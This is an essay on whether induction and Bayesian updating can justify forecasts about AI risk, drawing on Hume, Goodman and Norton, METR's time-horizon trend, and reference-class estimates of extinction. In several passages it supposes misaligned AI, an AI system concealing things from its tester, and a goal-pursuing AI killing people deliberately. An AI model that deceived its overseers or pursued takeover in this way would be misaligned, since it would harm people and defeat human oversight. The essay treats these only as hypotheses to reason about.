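# Can induction and Bayesian reasoning about AI risk be justified?

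## What has to be justified, and Hume's argument that it cannot be

The problem of induction is the question of what justifies drawing conclusions about unobserved things from observed ones. The Scottish philosopher David Hume gave the problem its best-known form in the eighteenth century, and philosophers still disagree about whether it can be solved. It matters to the debate over the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) because much of that debate is about systems that do not exist yet. Some people expect AI to cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of humanity's prospects, while others think this expectation is baseless. Many on both sides state their opinions as probabilities and revise them using Bayes's theorem, a rule for updating probabilities given new evidence, and they might naturally hope that the mathematics solves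 Hume's problem.

Put simply, pessimists claim that AI systems will become extremely powerful and that extremely powerful AI systems will destroy humanity. They usually expect this to happen through misaligned AI, meaning systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend. Optimists claim that AI will stay safe, because people have used it for decades and no system has wiped out humanity or come close.

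Suppose the pessimist has excellent evidence that today's systems misbehave in tests, and the optimist has an unbroken record of past years without a catastrophe. Neither has observed a system far more capable than the people overseeing it, so both are reasoning inductively, from what people have observed to what they have not. The simplest pattern of inductive inference is "all observed As have been B, so the next A will be B". The premises of such an inference can be true and its conclusion false, so a listener could accept all the evidence on both sides and still reject either conclusion without contradicting herself. The step from the premises to the conclusion therefore needs a justification.

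### Hume's dilemma

Hume published his argument in 1739, in *Of the inference from the impression to the idea*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature*. A shorter version followed in 1748, in *Sceptical Doubts concerning the Operations of the Understanding*, a section of his *Enquiry concerning Human Understanding*. In his example, bread of a certain look and texture has nourished people before, and everybody expects the next loaf like it to do the same. But nothing in the colour or texture shows a power to nourish. People learned that bread nourishes by eating it, and that experience covers only the loaves they ate.

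Hume argues that inferring from those loaves to the next one requires a further premise, roughly that unobserved cases resemble observed ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* calls this the Uniformity Principle. Hume then asks what kind of argument could establish it, and recognises only two.

A demonstrative argument works from the relations between ideas, and nobody can deny its conclusion without contradiction. In arithmetic, for example, three times five must equal half of thirty. The Uniformity Principle, however, can be denied without contradiction. Hume can imagine something that falls from the clouds and looks like snow but tastes of salt or burns like fire, and trees that flourish in December and decay in June. These things are absurd to expect, but they involve no contradiction, so no demonstrative argument can rule them out. A vastly capable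 AI system that harms nobody involves no contradiction either, nor does one that kills everyone after a century of harmless predecessors. Analysing the concepts of intelligence and goals will therefore not be enough by itself to determine which of these systems the world contains.

A probable argument, in Hume's terminology, is one that rests on experience. One such argument is that relying on the past has worked so far, but this supports relying on it in new cases only if those cases resemble the old ones. Every argument from experience assumes that unobserved cases resemble observed ones, so using one to prove that resemblance is, in Hume's phrase, "going in a circle". If demonstrative and probable arguments are the only kinds, no argument supports the Uniformity Principle, and no chain of reasoning leads from the loaves already eaten to a conclusion about the next one.

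Readers disagree about what follows from this. Hume himself kept trusting bread to nourish him. He was "quite satisfied" as an agent, but as a philosopher he wanted to know the foundation of the inference. He thought it came from custom rather than reasoning. After seeing flame and heat together many times, the mind expects heat when it sees flame. *Hume's Sceptical Doubts concerning Induction* describes a fashion among recent scholars for softening the argument by reinterpreting its aims. These scholars agree that Hume meant to show that induction "is not founded on reason", but disagree about what he meant by reason. On one reading, he was making a psychological claim about which mental faculty produces the inference, not judging whether the inference is any good. Most readers have nonetheless taken him to show that inductive conclusions lack justification, and an argument about AI has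 to answer that version of his argument.

### Circles, regresses and bare assumptions

Some circular arguments are easier to spot than others. An argument is premise-circular if its conclusion is among its premises. An example is "Future AI systems will be safe, because all AI systems, past and future, are safe." Nobody who doubted the conclusion would accept the premise. An argument for a rule of inference is rule-circular if it uses that same rule. For example, a forecaster might argue that extrapolating from the record is reliable because it has mostly produced true predictions. Her conclusion is not among her premises, and the past successes she cites may all be genuine. But her step from past successes to general reliability is itself an extrapolation from the record.

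A serious worry about rule-circular support is that it can also back a rule that has mostly failed. For example, when most observed cases have gone one way, a gambler might always conclude that most cases do not go that way, and bet accordingly. If his bets have mostly failed, his rule gives him a reason to expect them to succeed, so his method passes the same test as the forecaster's. Some philosophers still consider such support harmless for a rule so basic that nothing deeper could back it.

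One could also deny that there is a circle. The Uniformity Principle is vague, because the future resembles the past in some respects and differs in others. A person of thirty-nine has been under forty on every birthday so far, but won't be on the next one. Different inferences depend on different resemblances, so several philosophers, including Elliott Sober, John Norton and Samir Okasha, have argued that no single principle supports all induction. On their view, each inference has its own factual assumption, which is supported by a further inference with its own assumption, and this leads to a regress instead of a circle. Hume had seen something like it in the *Treatise*, where he remarks that each answer to his question gives rise to another question of the same kind, "in infinitum".

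An inquirer tired of the regress can also stop and assert something without giving a reason. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, the sceptical argument from regress goes back to Greek philosophy, and it leaves anyone who keeps asking for reasons with an infinite regress, a circle or an ungrounded belief. These three options are called Agrippa's trilemma, and the optimist faces them too. If asked why the next system should be safe, she can answer that the earlier ones were. If asked why that matters, she might say that developers test each system before release and the tests catch dangerous faults. If asked why the tests will go on catching them, she can cite their past success, which is circular if all she has is the rule that past success continues. She can instead cite some further fact about how the tests work and face the question again, or she can say that one has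 to start somewhere.

None of these is obviously disreputable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skepticism* traces three standard theories of justification to this argument: foundationalism, in which some starting points are accepted without further support; coherentism, in which beliefs support one another; and infinitism, in which the regress continues without end. For induction, Ludwig Wittgenstein held that some principles are "hinges" that inquiry depends on and that need no argument, and Crispin Wright has argued that we are entitled to hold the Uniformity Principle without one. Wesley Salmon objected that postulates of this sort make scientific method a matter of faith.

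The regress is probably the most useful diagnosis for disputes about AI, because it focuses on particular assumptions. For example, someone may be assuming that tests which catch faults in weak systems will also catch them in strong ones. People can look for evidence about that, although the evidence will bring assumptions of its own. Pointing out that someone assumes nature is uniform doesn't help settle a dispute between a pessimist and an optimist, because everybody assumes it.

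### What Bayes's theorem supplies

Hume's point about demonstration rules out a proof that the next loaf will nourish, but it does not obviously rule out a proof that the next loaf will *probably* nourish. Probability theory looks like the place to find such a proof. Thomas Bayes's essay on probability appeared in 1764, after his death, and he may have written it in direct response to Hume's *Enquiry*.

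Write H for a hypothesis and E for a piece of evidence. P(H) is the prior, the probability someone gives to H before taking E into account. P(H | E), the probability of H given E, is the posterior, the probability after taking E into account. Bayes's theorem connects them:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

The same formula holds for the negation of H. Dividing the formula for H by the formula for not-H makes P(E) drop out, and what remains is the odds form:

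P(H | E) / P(not-H | E) = (P(E | H) / P(E | not-H)) × (P(H) / P(not-H))

The posterior odds are the likelihood ratio times the prior odds. The likelihood ratio here is the probability of the evidence if H is true divided by its probability if H is false. A person who learns E and adopts her old P(H | E) as her new probability for H follows the rule of conditionalisation.

In an invented example, a tester thinks it 1% likely that an AI system is misaligned. The system then conceals something from her, and she judges such concealment ten times as probable in a misaligned system as in an aligned one. Multiplying her prior odds of 1 to 99 by ten gives 10 to 99, which is a probability of 10/109, or about 9%. Counting cases gives the same answer. Of 10,000 systems like this one, 100 would be misaligned and 9,900 aligned. If half of the misaligned systems and one in twenty of the aligned ones conceal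 something, that makes 50 misaligned systems and 495 aligned ones. So 50 of the 545 systems that conceal something are misaligned, again about 9%. Although the evidence is strong, the tester should still think misalignment unlikely, because her prior probability was so low.

All this is arithmetic, and Hume's argument does not touch it. But a colleague who started at 10% ends at about 53% on the same evidence, and another who started at 0.1% ends at about 1%. If the tester decides that aligned systems conceal things quite often too, so that the likelihood ratio is 2, she ends at about 2%. The theorem contains neither the prior nor the likelihoods. She has to bring them, and when she explains why she thinks concealment a mark of misaligned systems, she will presumably cite systems she has studied before and suppose that this one is like them. That supposition is the one Hume asked about. (Whether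 people with different priors would at least converge after enough shared evidence is a separate question, and the answer depends on whether they agree about the likelihoods.)

An urn example shows how much the assumptions contribute. Suppose someone draws balls from an urn of white and black balls in unknown proportion, putting each ball back before drawing again. If she gives every proportion the same prior probability, then after n white balls in N draws, the probability that the next ball is white is (n + 1)/(N + 2). This formula, Laplace's rule of succession, gives 101/102, or about 99%, after 100 white balls in 100 draws. An optimist could count each AI system that caused no catastrophe as a white ball, and 100 such systems would then seem to prove that the next one has a 99% chance of causing none.

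The 99% depends on the prior. Rudolf Carnap studied a family of such rules, which for two colours have the form (n + k)/(N + 2k), where k is any positive number. Setting k to 1 gives Laplace's rule. With k at 10 the same hundred white balls yield 92%, and with k at 100 they yield 67%. The axioms of probability allow all these values of k and give no reason to prefer one. Being as impartial as possible does not help either. If the drawer gives equal probability to every possible *sequence* of colours, instead of every proportion, then after a hundred white balls the next ball is still equally likely to be white or black. Her estimate will stay at 50% whatever she draws. The "No-Free-Lunch" theorems of learning theory generalise this result. If every possible sequence of events has the same probability, no learning algorithm can be expected to do better than random guessing.

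The calculation also assumes that all the draws come from one urn. The corresponding condition in probability theory is exchangeability, which means that the order of the observations does not affect their probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats exchangeability as a natural formal version of Hume's assumption that the future resembles the past. A pessimist about AI denies exchangeability because she thinks that at some point the balls start coming from a different urn. No number of white balls from the old urn can refute her unless something links the two.

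So Bayesian reasoning does not escape the dilemma. It keeps assumptions, observations and conclusions consistent with one another, and it requires each assumption to be stated as a number. Colin Howson regarded this as a partial solution and held that inductive reasoning is justified to the extent that it is sound "given appropriate premises". This is useful, but in the AI debate people usually disagree about which premises are appropriate.

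### Hume enlisted against predictions of doom

One essay, written for a contest on AI risk, uses Hume to argue against confident predictions of catastrophe. It takes from him the premises that knowledge of causes and effects comes from experience and that societies develop in ways too complicated for anybody to foresee. It criticizes a style of reasoning in which people keep thinking about an argument until they believe it. For example, a forecaster might imagine having spent the whole history of AI research in isolation, knowing only how many researchers and how much computing power there were each year and that nobody had yet built human-level AI. The forecaster then estimates when it will arrive. The essay recommends putting more weight on experiments with actual systems and widening one's probability distribution over whether advanced AI will lead to catastrophe.

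Much of this is sound and faithful to Hume. Hume says that Adam, with perfect reasoning powers but no experience, could not have worked out from looking at clear, running water that he would drown in it. Whether a superintelligent system would kill people is also a question about cause and effect, so a definition of superintelligence will not answer it. Hume also advised people making practical plans not to rely on too long a chain of consequences, since something is sure to upset it. A chain of ten steps, each 90% likely given the ones before, by itself makes its conclusion only about 35% likely. A pessimist may fairly reply that some of her premises come from experience, for instance of how capable agents have treated weaker ones. One reader of the essay similarly objected that the line between empirical and theoretical work is very blurry. But the objection to long armchair arguments still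 holds, because length and uncertain steps weaken a chain wherever the steps come from.

As an empiricist, Hume holds that we learn about the world by observing it. In his argument about induction, he also asks what our observations establish about anything we have not observed, and his answer applies to reassuring observations as much as to alarming ones. If there is any suspicion that the course of nature may change, he writes, "all experience becomes useless". A reader who uses Hume to dismiss the prediction that future AI will be lethal therefore cannot treat the absence of catastrophe so far as evidence of future safety without further justification.

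Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for arguing that advanced AI would probably kill everyone, makes this point with a fable. In *'Empiricism!' as Anti-Epistemology*, the spokesman for a Ponzi scheme urges listeners to ignore all theory and look at the data, which show that everyone who invested has received 144% of their money back after two years. An epistemologist objects that the spokesman is still making an assumption. The record may be accurate, but it fits both the hypothesis that the fund is sound and the hypothesis that it pays out only until new money stops coming in. Nelson Goodman had described the general problem decades earlier. He defined an object as "grue" if it is observed before a certain time and is green, or is not observed before then and is blue. Every emerald examined before that time is both green and grue, yet the two descriptions yield different predictions about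 emeralds examined afterwards. The AI record has the same ambiguity, because every system so far has been both "non-catastrophic" and "non-catastrophic while too weak to cause a catastrophe". Choosing which description to extend to future systems requires some view of how AI systems work, so predictions from the record still depend on theory.

None of this reduces the record to a hunch. The essay's argument depends on readers judging that experiments on real systems are better evidence than speculation, and that may well be correct. But readers who make that judgement already trust induction and are comparing one inductive argument with another. Hume's scepticism cannot support the judgement, because it does not rank inductive arguments.

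The same reader pointed out that advice to be less certain is not neutral. Catastrophe either happens or does not, so becoming less certain moves an estimate away from the nearer extreme, down from 95% or up from 0.1%. The reader thought most people with estimates below 0.5% were significantly overconfident, and argued that nobody can consistently give catastrophe a probability below 0.5% while also thinking there is a better than 10% chance that they will later hold a well-founded estimate above 5%.

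The constraint applies to anyone whose probabilities are coherent, meaning that they obey the axioms of probability, and who expects to update by conditionalisation. Her probability today must equal the average of the probabilities she might hold after seeing the evidence, each weighted by her present probability of ending up there. If she gives a 10% chance to ending at 5%, that possibility contributes 0.1 × 0.05, or 0.5%, to the average, and the others cannot contribute less than zero, so her present estimate must be at least 0.5%. The same reasoning caps high estimates. If she sees a 10% chance that good evidence will bring her down to 50%, that possibility contributes 5% and the others contribute at most 90%, so her present estimate cannot be above 95%.

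The reply is mathematically correct, and it shows that people are inconsistent when they say nobody can know what AI will do but treat the risk as negligible. It does not refute an optimist who thinks future evidence is very unlikely to alarm her. If she puts the chance that future evidence will justify a 5% estimate at one in a thousand instead of one in ten, the minimum for her present estimate falls from 0.5% to 0.005%. She would then have to explain why alarming evidence is so improbable, and she would most likely answer that there has been so little of it so far.

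## Extending the trend in the length of tasks AI can complete

Just as optimists cite the years without a catastrophe, pessimists cite the increasing length of the tasks AI systems can complete. If this growth continues, systems that can now do an afternoon's programming will soon be able to do a month's, and pessimists expect such systems to be far harder to control. The measurements behind this argument are unusually good for the AI debate, but extending the trend into the future requires assumptions that go beyond them.

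### What a time horizon measures

The measurements come from METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI systems. Its main measure is the 50% time horizon, the length of task at which a system has an even chance of success. A task's length is the time a skilled person needs to complete it.

To find it, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt a set of tasks as quickly as they can. It usually takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the length of the task. Some tasks yield no reliable times, and there METR falls back on an expert's estimate. According to Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, this happened for 29% of the 228 tasks. METR then runs each AI agent six times on every task and fits a curve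 to the results:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here p is the probability that the agent succeeds at a task that takes a person t minutes. A more capable agent has a higher α, and β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When p is one half, the left side of the equation is zero, so the 50% time horizon is 2^(α/β) minutes.

People often misread the result, as one of the measure's main authors complained in a note for METR (2026). A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about two hours, not to how long the agent can work alone. Agents usually finish such tasks several times faster than people do. An agent's chance of success also varies between tasks of similar length, rather than being 50% on each. When METR put the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5 at about 2 hours 17 minutes, the agent always succeeded at about a third of the tasks between 90 minutes and 3 hours,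 always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The tasks also have clear goals that software can check, and the people METR timed were new to them, as a freelancer would be. An experienced employee might need much less time for the same work.

### One record, three growth rates

Plotted on a logarithmic scale against release dates, the horizons of the best systems lie close to a straight line, which means they have grown roughly exponentially. The method does not force this result because, as Nguyen and Fithian point out, it estimates the horizons without using the release dates.

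The slope of the trend line depends on the year it starts. METR's revised table from January 2026 shows the horizon doubling about every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024 (METR 2026). The best system in that table, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of 320 minutes. If the horizon doubles every T days, after d days it will be 320 × 2^(d/T) minutes. The table below applies this formula to each rate, and its last column shows how long the horizon would take to reach 167 hours, roughly a month of full-time work. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, quote METR's 2025 prediction that AI systems would be able to automate many month-long software tasks within five years.

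| Stretch of the past extended | Doubling time | Growth in one year | Horizon after one year | Time to a month of work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times | 19 hours | 32 months |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times | 37 hours | 21 months |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17.4 times | 93 hours | 14 months |

So two forecasters can accept all the measurements and still differ by a factor of almost five about the horizon a year later. Extending the trend since 2024 assumes that whatever sped up progress will last, while extending the trend since 2019 assumes that the speedup was temporary or partly noise. The data show that the horizon has grown faster since 2024 but not why, so they cannot settle which trend to extend.

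The starting point is uncertain too. METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.5's horizon was 170 to 729 minutes. In March, METR (2026) reported a mistake in its curve-fitting. Correcting it lowered recent horizons by up to 20%. If the full 20% applies to Opus 4.5, its horizon was 256 minutes and the projections for a year later run from about 15 to 74 hours. The correction would also lengthen the doubling times slightly, because it lowered earlier horizons by less.

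The estimated trend also depends on the choice of tasks. METR's January revision shortened the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131, mostly because the set of tasks changed. On the new set, two versions of GPT-4 scored 35% and 57% lower than before and GPT-5 scored 55% higher, which made the trend steeper although the systems themselves had not changed. METR considers the new tasks an improvement, but it selected them without a rigid rule and thinks their difficulty probably follows a slightly different distribution.

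A reanalysis from November 2026 is more reassuring about the slope. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) carried the uncertainty in the human times through the whole calculation. The doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, although a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. This makes sense because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same number moves the whole line up or down without changing its slope. The slope would change if the error grew with task length, for instance if METR had its strongest people attempt the hardest tasks and so underestimated the length of those tasks in particular. ErnestScribbler could not test for this without more data.

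METR's tests could not have shown which projection was right. All three end above 16 hours, and since May 2026 METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people successfully on just five of those.

METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some capabilities were still improving exponentially. AI systems did worse on tasks that require judgement. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the tests useful,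 though the newest systems had moved in a year from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar".

Applying METR's results to ordinary work requires a further inference. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam compared projections of METR's 80% horizon with figures OpenAI and Google had released about their own research. By his estimate, AI succeeded 80% of the time at tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google, so the projections were too high by factors of 33 and 41. Part of the gap comes from comparing newcomers' times with specialists' times, which Naam thinks could account for a factor of ten at most. He also argues that the gap is growing. If so, someone could be right about the trend in METR's tests and still badly overestimate what AI will do at work.

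### Goodman's new riddle of induction

Better measurements would reduce this uncertainty, but even perfect ones would not eliminate it, for the reason Nelson Goodman gave in his argument about "grue" in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955).

Goodman points out that if one piece of copper conducts electricity, that is a reason to think other pieces do, but if one man in a room is a third son, that is no reason to think the other men there are too. Both inferences go from "this A is B" to "other As are B", so their shared form cannot be what makes the copper inference good.

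"Grue" makes the problem much worse. Something is grue if it is green and somebody examines it before the end of 2026, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. Every emerald examined so far confirms both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue". But the first hypothesis implies that an emerald a miner first digs up in January 2027 is green, and the second implies that it is blue. (The grue hypothesis requires the emeralds still underground at the end of 2026 to be blue, but it doesn't require any emerald to change colour.) With other invented words in place of "grue", the same green emeralds could support any prediction about the next one.

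Whether a colour word's definition mentions a time depends on which words a speaker starts from, and logic does not favour one starting point over another. This is Goodman's reply to the objection that "grue" is a trick word because its definition mentions a time and the definition of "green" does not. He defines "bleen" as applying to things examined before the end of 2026 if they are blue, and to all other things if they are green. A community that grew up with "grue" and "bleen" as its basic colour words would have to mention a time to define "green", which applies to things examined before the end of 2026 if they are grue, and to all other things if they are bleen.

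Hume asked what justifies expecting a regularity to continue. In his "new riddle" of induction, Goodman asked which regularities we should expect to continue, since any set of observations fits countless regularities that diverge later.

### A curve that flattens next year

The same construction works for METR's trend. A curve that matches the exponential exactly until the end of 2026 and stays level from then on fits METR's measurements so far exactly as well as the exponential does. The likelihood ratio between the two hypotheses is therefore 1, so a forecaster who starts out thinking the stall is a thousand times less likely than continued growth still thinks so after seeing all the data. Her confidence that growth will continue past 2026 comes entirely from her prior.

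She may object that the stalling curve contains an arbitrary date. But someone could measure AI by a "stretched horizon", which equals METR's horizon until the end of 2026 and afterwards multiplies it by two for every doubling time that has passed since then. The stretched horizon keeps doubling at its usual rate if METR's horizon stalls, but starts doubling twice as often if METR's horizon keeps doubling. Someone who had always used the stretched horizon would therefore see the stall as a continuation of the past trend and METR's continued doubling as a break from it.

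Stalling is only one possibility. METR based its January trend on eleven leading systems released since 2023, plus three older ones. Given any eleven points with different dates and any value for next year, some polynomial of degree eleven or less passes exactly through them all. Philosophers say that the data underdetermine the curve.

Nobody seriously proposes such curves, but Ge and colleagues have proposed an alternative to the exponential that many people would find natural. They fitted a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises ever faster until it reaches half its final height and then levels off, to METR's horizons for 15 leading systems released up to November 2025. The halfway point fell on 6 June 2025, so on this curve progress had already begun to slow. The mean squared error was 27, against 340 for METR's exponential. The comparison somewhat favours the sigmoid, because it has an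 extra parameter and because the errors are measured in minutes, which gives the large recent horizons most of the weight, whereas METR had fitted the logarithms of the horizons. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the two fits are not directly comparable, and say that the data alone cannot rule out either continued exponential growth or a plateau.

Later systems seem to have ruled out this particular sigmoid. The best systems of mid-2025 had horizons of around 100 minutes on the tasks METR then used, so a curve halfway up at that point should level off at around 200 minutes. By early 2026, on Naam's reading of METR's chart, Claude Mythos Preview had an 80% horizon of four hours, and its 50% horizon must be longer still. This is evidence against the view that the plateau had already begun, but not against a sigmoid that bends later. Ge and colleagues also offer a model with a later bend. It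 treats ability as the product of two sigmoids, one for the basic language model and one for training it to reason step by step, and the reasoning sigmoid reaches its halfway point in June 2026. They also prove that a product of several evenly spaced sigmoids can grow roughly exponentially at first and then level off once the last component has matured. On this account, the past trend came from a series of technologies, and it will continue only if new ones keep arriving in time.

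METR considers a sigmoid a poor choice because it has seen no sign of growth slowing down. It adds that the early part of a sigmoid looks just like an exponential, so small changes in the data can produce very different estimates of the ceiling. This is a good reason to distrust any specific estimate. But it also means that the lack of a slowdown so far is weak evidence against a ceiling above the present level, since a sigmoid with a high ceiling would look the same at this stage.

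### Can entrenchment choose the curve?

Goodman's solution relies on how people have used words in the past. People have used "green" in successful and unsuccessful predictions for thousands of years, and hardly anyone has used "grue" in any, so Goodman calls "green" much better entrenched. When two hypotheses fit the evidence equally well but conflict about new cases, he recommends the one whose terms are better entrenched. A new term can inherit entrenchment from a broader, older one, so scientists can still adopt new vocabulary.

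This is enough to reject the curve that stalls at the end of 2026, since nobody has a habit of predicting that quantities will double until that date and then stop. It also rejects the stretched horizon. The sigmoid is a harder case, because biologists have long used sigmoids to predict the growth of populations, and economists use them for the spread of new technologies. Exponential growth has a long history of use too. Both curves describe the same quantity, METR's horizon, so the entrenchment of that quantity cannot favour one over the other. (The exponential may be simpler, but simplicity is a different reason from entrenchment.)

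METR's horizon is also barely entrenched. METR introduced it in March 2025, so people have been making predictions with it for less than two years. It might inherit entrenchment from the much older idea of how long a job takes a person, which employers have long used in planning. But employers used that idea to predict what people would do, and it does not always predict what AI will do. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's finding that the time people needed for video-understanding tasks was a poor predictor of AI success, and a study by Mertens and colleagues with a similar result for a wide range of paid work.

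Even among METR's own software tasks, those that take humans longer are not always much harder for AI. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how hard each task is for AI from which systems solved it. They found that difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and those that take 30, but rises fairly steadily outside that range. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although METR's chart shows both as equal tenfold increases. They also calculated each system's general ability without converting it into human time. After rescaling, these abilities matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly.

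METR's chart could be tracking either the length of task a system can do or its general ability, measured on a scale that happens to resemble minutes. The two have nearly coincided so far, but they might diverge on tasks longer than about 30 hours, for which METR's suite had no data. If difficulty rises steeply there, the horizon will grow more slowly even if ability grows steadily. If difficulty flattens out, the horizon will grow faster. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason in advance to expect the old relationship to continue. Green has a longer history of use in predictions than grue, but neither of these quantities has much of a history, so entrenchment doesn't help us choose which one to extend.

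A more basic worry is that Goodman's answer, even where it is clear, only identifies the predictions people are in the habit of making. It doesn't explain why those predictions should come true. Defending well-entrenched terms by saying they have served people well so far would be rule-circular, and Goodman did not offer that defence. He thought an accurate description of good inductive practice was all the justification a philosopher could provide.

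### Norton's local facts

The philosopher of science John Norton thinks it is a mistake to search for a general rule of induction. In *A Material Theory of Induction* (2003), he compares two inferences about melting points. The first concludes that all samples of bismuth melt at 271°C because some do. The second concludes that all samples of wax melt at 91°C because some do. The first inference is excellent and the second is terrible, though they have the same form. Norton attributes the difference to facts about the materials. Bismuth is a chemical element, and samples of an element generally share their physical properties, while "wax" is a name for many different mixtures.

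On Norton's material theory, an inference is good or bad because of its subject matter, whereas on formal theories it is good or bad because of its form. He sums this up as "All induction is local." Background facts license each inductive inference within some domain, and no rule licenses inferences in every domain. This also gives a fairly quick answer to the grue problem. Chemistry and mineralogy explain why emeralds are green, and that explanation doesn't involve the date when someone first examines one.

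To apply the theory to METR's trend, one asks what has been making the horizon grow and whether those causes will continue, rather than whether an exponential is the right kind of curve. The causes usually proposed are the computing power that companies use for training, the money they spend, and improvements in algorithms, which are the methods they use to turn computing power into capable systems.

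Growth in computing power has the most tangible support, because chip orders and half-built data centres are more direct evidence about next year than a line on a chart. But it may not explain the recent speed-up. METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic in 2026. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR's report estimates that scores on Anthropic's own capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused this. If that is right, steady growth in compute gives a forecaster a reason to extend the slower, older trend, but she needs some other fact to justify extending the faster one.

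Spending pays for computing power, researchers and experiments, and it depends on what investors expect. Nguyen and Fithian suggest that METR's chart has itself helped convince people that AI will bring good returns, so belief in the trend may help sustain it. This causal loop involves no fallacy, since investors who believe in the trend do pay for data centres. But the loop can run in reverse, so a forecaster who counts on continued spending is assuming that nothing will disappoint investors. How much spending matters is in dispute. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, in which faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the recent speed-up.

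Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's estimate that about 80% of the acceleration at Anthropic came from researchers' use of AI in their work, though METR considers this number very uncertain. If better AI speeds up the research that produces better AI, that is the kind of local fact that could justify extending the steep recent trend, or even projecting a steeper one. METR also saw no sign of a major obstacle in algorithms, computing power or data over the next 12 months.

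This is the most relevant evidence available, but there are good reasons not to give it too much weight. METR said it was not confident in its finding about obstacles, and its understanding of them had changed several times during the investigation. Anthropic removed from the public report most of the evidence that METR found most useful, so outsiders have to rely on METR's judgement. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and METR thinks it may exaggerate the real improvement. Growth before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the later growth look more impressive than it was.

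### Does the regress matter?

Each of these facts is partly about the future, so each needs its own inductive support. A forecaster expects the data centres to open because companies usually finish projects they have spent so much on. She expects researchers to find new algorithms because they have found them before. On Norton's theory, each of these inferences needs its own licensing fact, for instance that many algorithms remain to be discovered, and that fact needs support in turn. The objection is that this regress makes every justified prediction depend on infinitely many others.

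Norton agrees that the chains of support exist but denies that they recreate Hume's problem. In *A Material Dissolution of the Problem of Induction* (2014), he argues that the problem arises only if there is a universal rule of induction. Justifying such a rule by itself is circular, and justifying it by another rule raises the same question about that rule. Without a universal rule, this argument does not apply. That leaves the ordinary work of science, in which facts about elements support inferences about bismuth, and facts about atoms support the facts about elements. Norton expects the lines of support to cross and loop back, so that facts support one another like the stones of an arch.

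This removes the version of Hume's argument that is about rules, but a sceptic can restate the argument without them. She can take all the claims that anybody accepts about unobserved things, including every fact Norton uses to license an inference, and point out that the observations do not entail them. The claims may support one another, but she wants to know why anyone should think the whole set is true. Norton can reply that nobody ever infers everything at once from bare observations, so there is no such inference to justify. This is a fair description of how scientists work, but it doesn't explain why one set of mutually supporting claims is more likely to be true than another that fits the same observations, such as one in which both chemistry and emeralds are different from 2027 onwards.

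People arguing about AI do not need to answer that sceptic, because they agree about chemistry and much else. Their regress can stop at the first fact both sides accept. For bismuth, they soon reach one. For computing power over the next year or two, they may find one in contracts and construction schedules. It is much less clear that they can find one for research done mostly by AI systems. When METR visited Anthropic, researchers there still used AI mainly as an assistant, and METR saw only signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. A forecaster who extends the steepest trend for several years is assuming that research will keep speeding up after that change, but nobody has yet observed a laboratory that has gone through it.

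## Estimating the risk from past inventions, extinctions and accidents

No laboratory has yet handed its research over to AI systems, so forecasters have no trend to extend when predicting what would follow. They can instead count how often similar events ended in catastrophe, just as insurers price a driver's policy by checking how often similar drivers have had accidents. Statisticians call such a set of past cases a reference class.

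The economist Zach Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, applied this method to the possibility that superhuman AI will drive humanity extinct. He concluded that reference classes support a probability of extinction by 2070 between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6. He means this as a prior, which forecasters should adjust in response to arguments specific to AI. He calls the exercise rough and non-academic, but he knew of no earlier attempt.

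### Five kinds of precedent

Freitas-Groff used five reference classes for extinction. The table gives his lowest and highest figures for each class and his weighted average, all for fifty years.

| Reference class | Lowest | Highest | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other species after a newly dominant species arrives | 0 | 67% | 6.7% |
| Known threats of human extinction | 0 | 0.056% | 0.005% |
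| Threatening inventions | 0.61% | 6.3% | 3.9% |
| AI systems to date | 0 | 0.10% | 0.07% |
| Defects in consumer products | about 1 in 5 billion | 58.5% | 2.3% |

The highest figure comes from the arrival of humans. About half of all megafauna species (large animals such as mammoths) and 67% of megafauna genera died out shortly after people reached them. These extinctions took thousands of years, so Freitas-Groff had to decide how much of that effect an AI could match in fifty. He gave half the weight to the assumption that AI would move at the pace of a biological species, which reduces the fifty-year risk to about zero. He gave the other half to the assumption that AI would do as much computation in fifty years as humans had in their whole history, which leaves the figure unchanged.

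AI belongs with known threats such as asteroids, exploding stars, nuclear war and engineered pathogens because people argue that it, too, could kill everyone. Freitas-Groff expects the figures for these threats to be too low for AI, since it is hard to kill everyone by accident and a system pursuing goals might do it on purpose.

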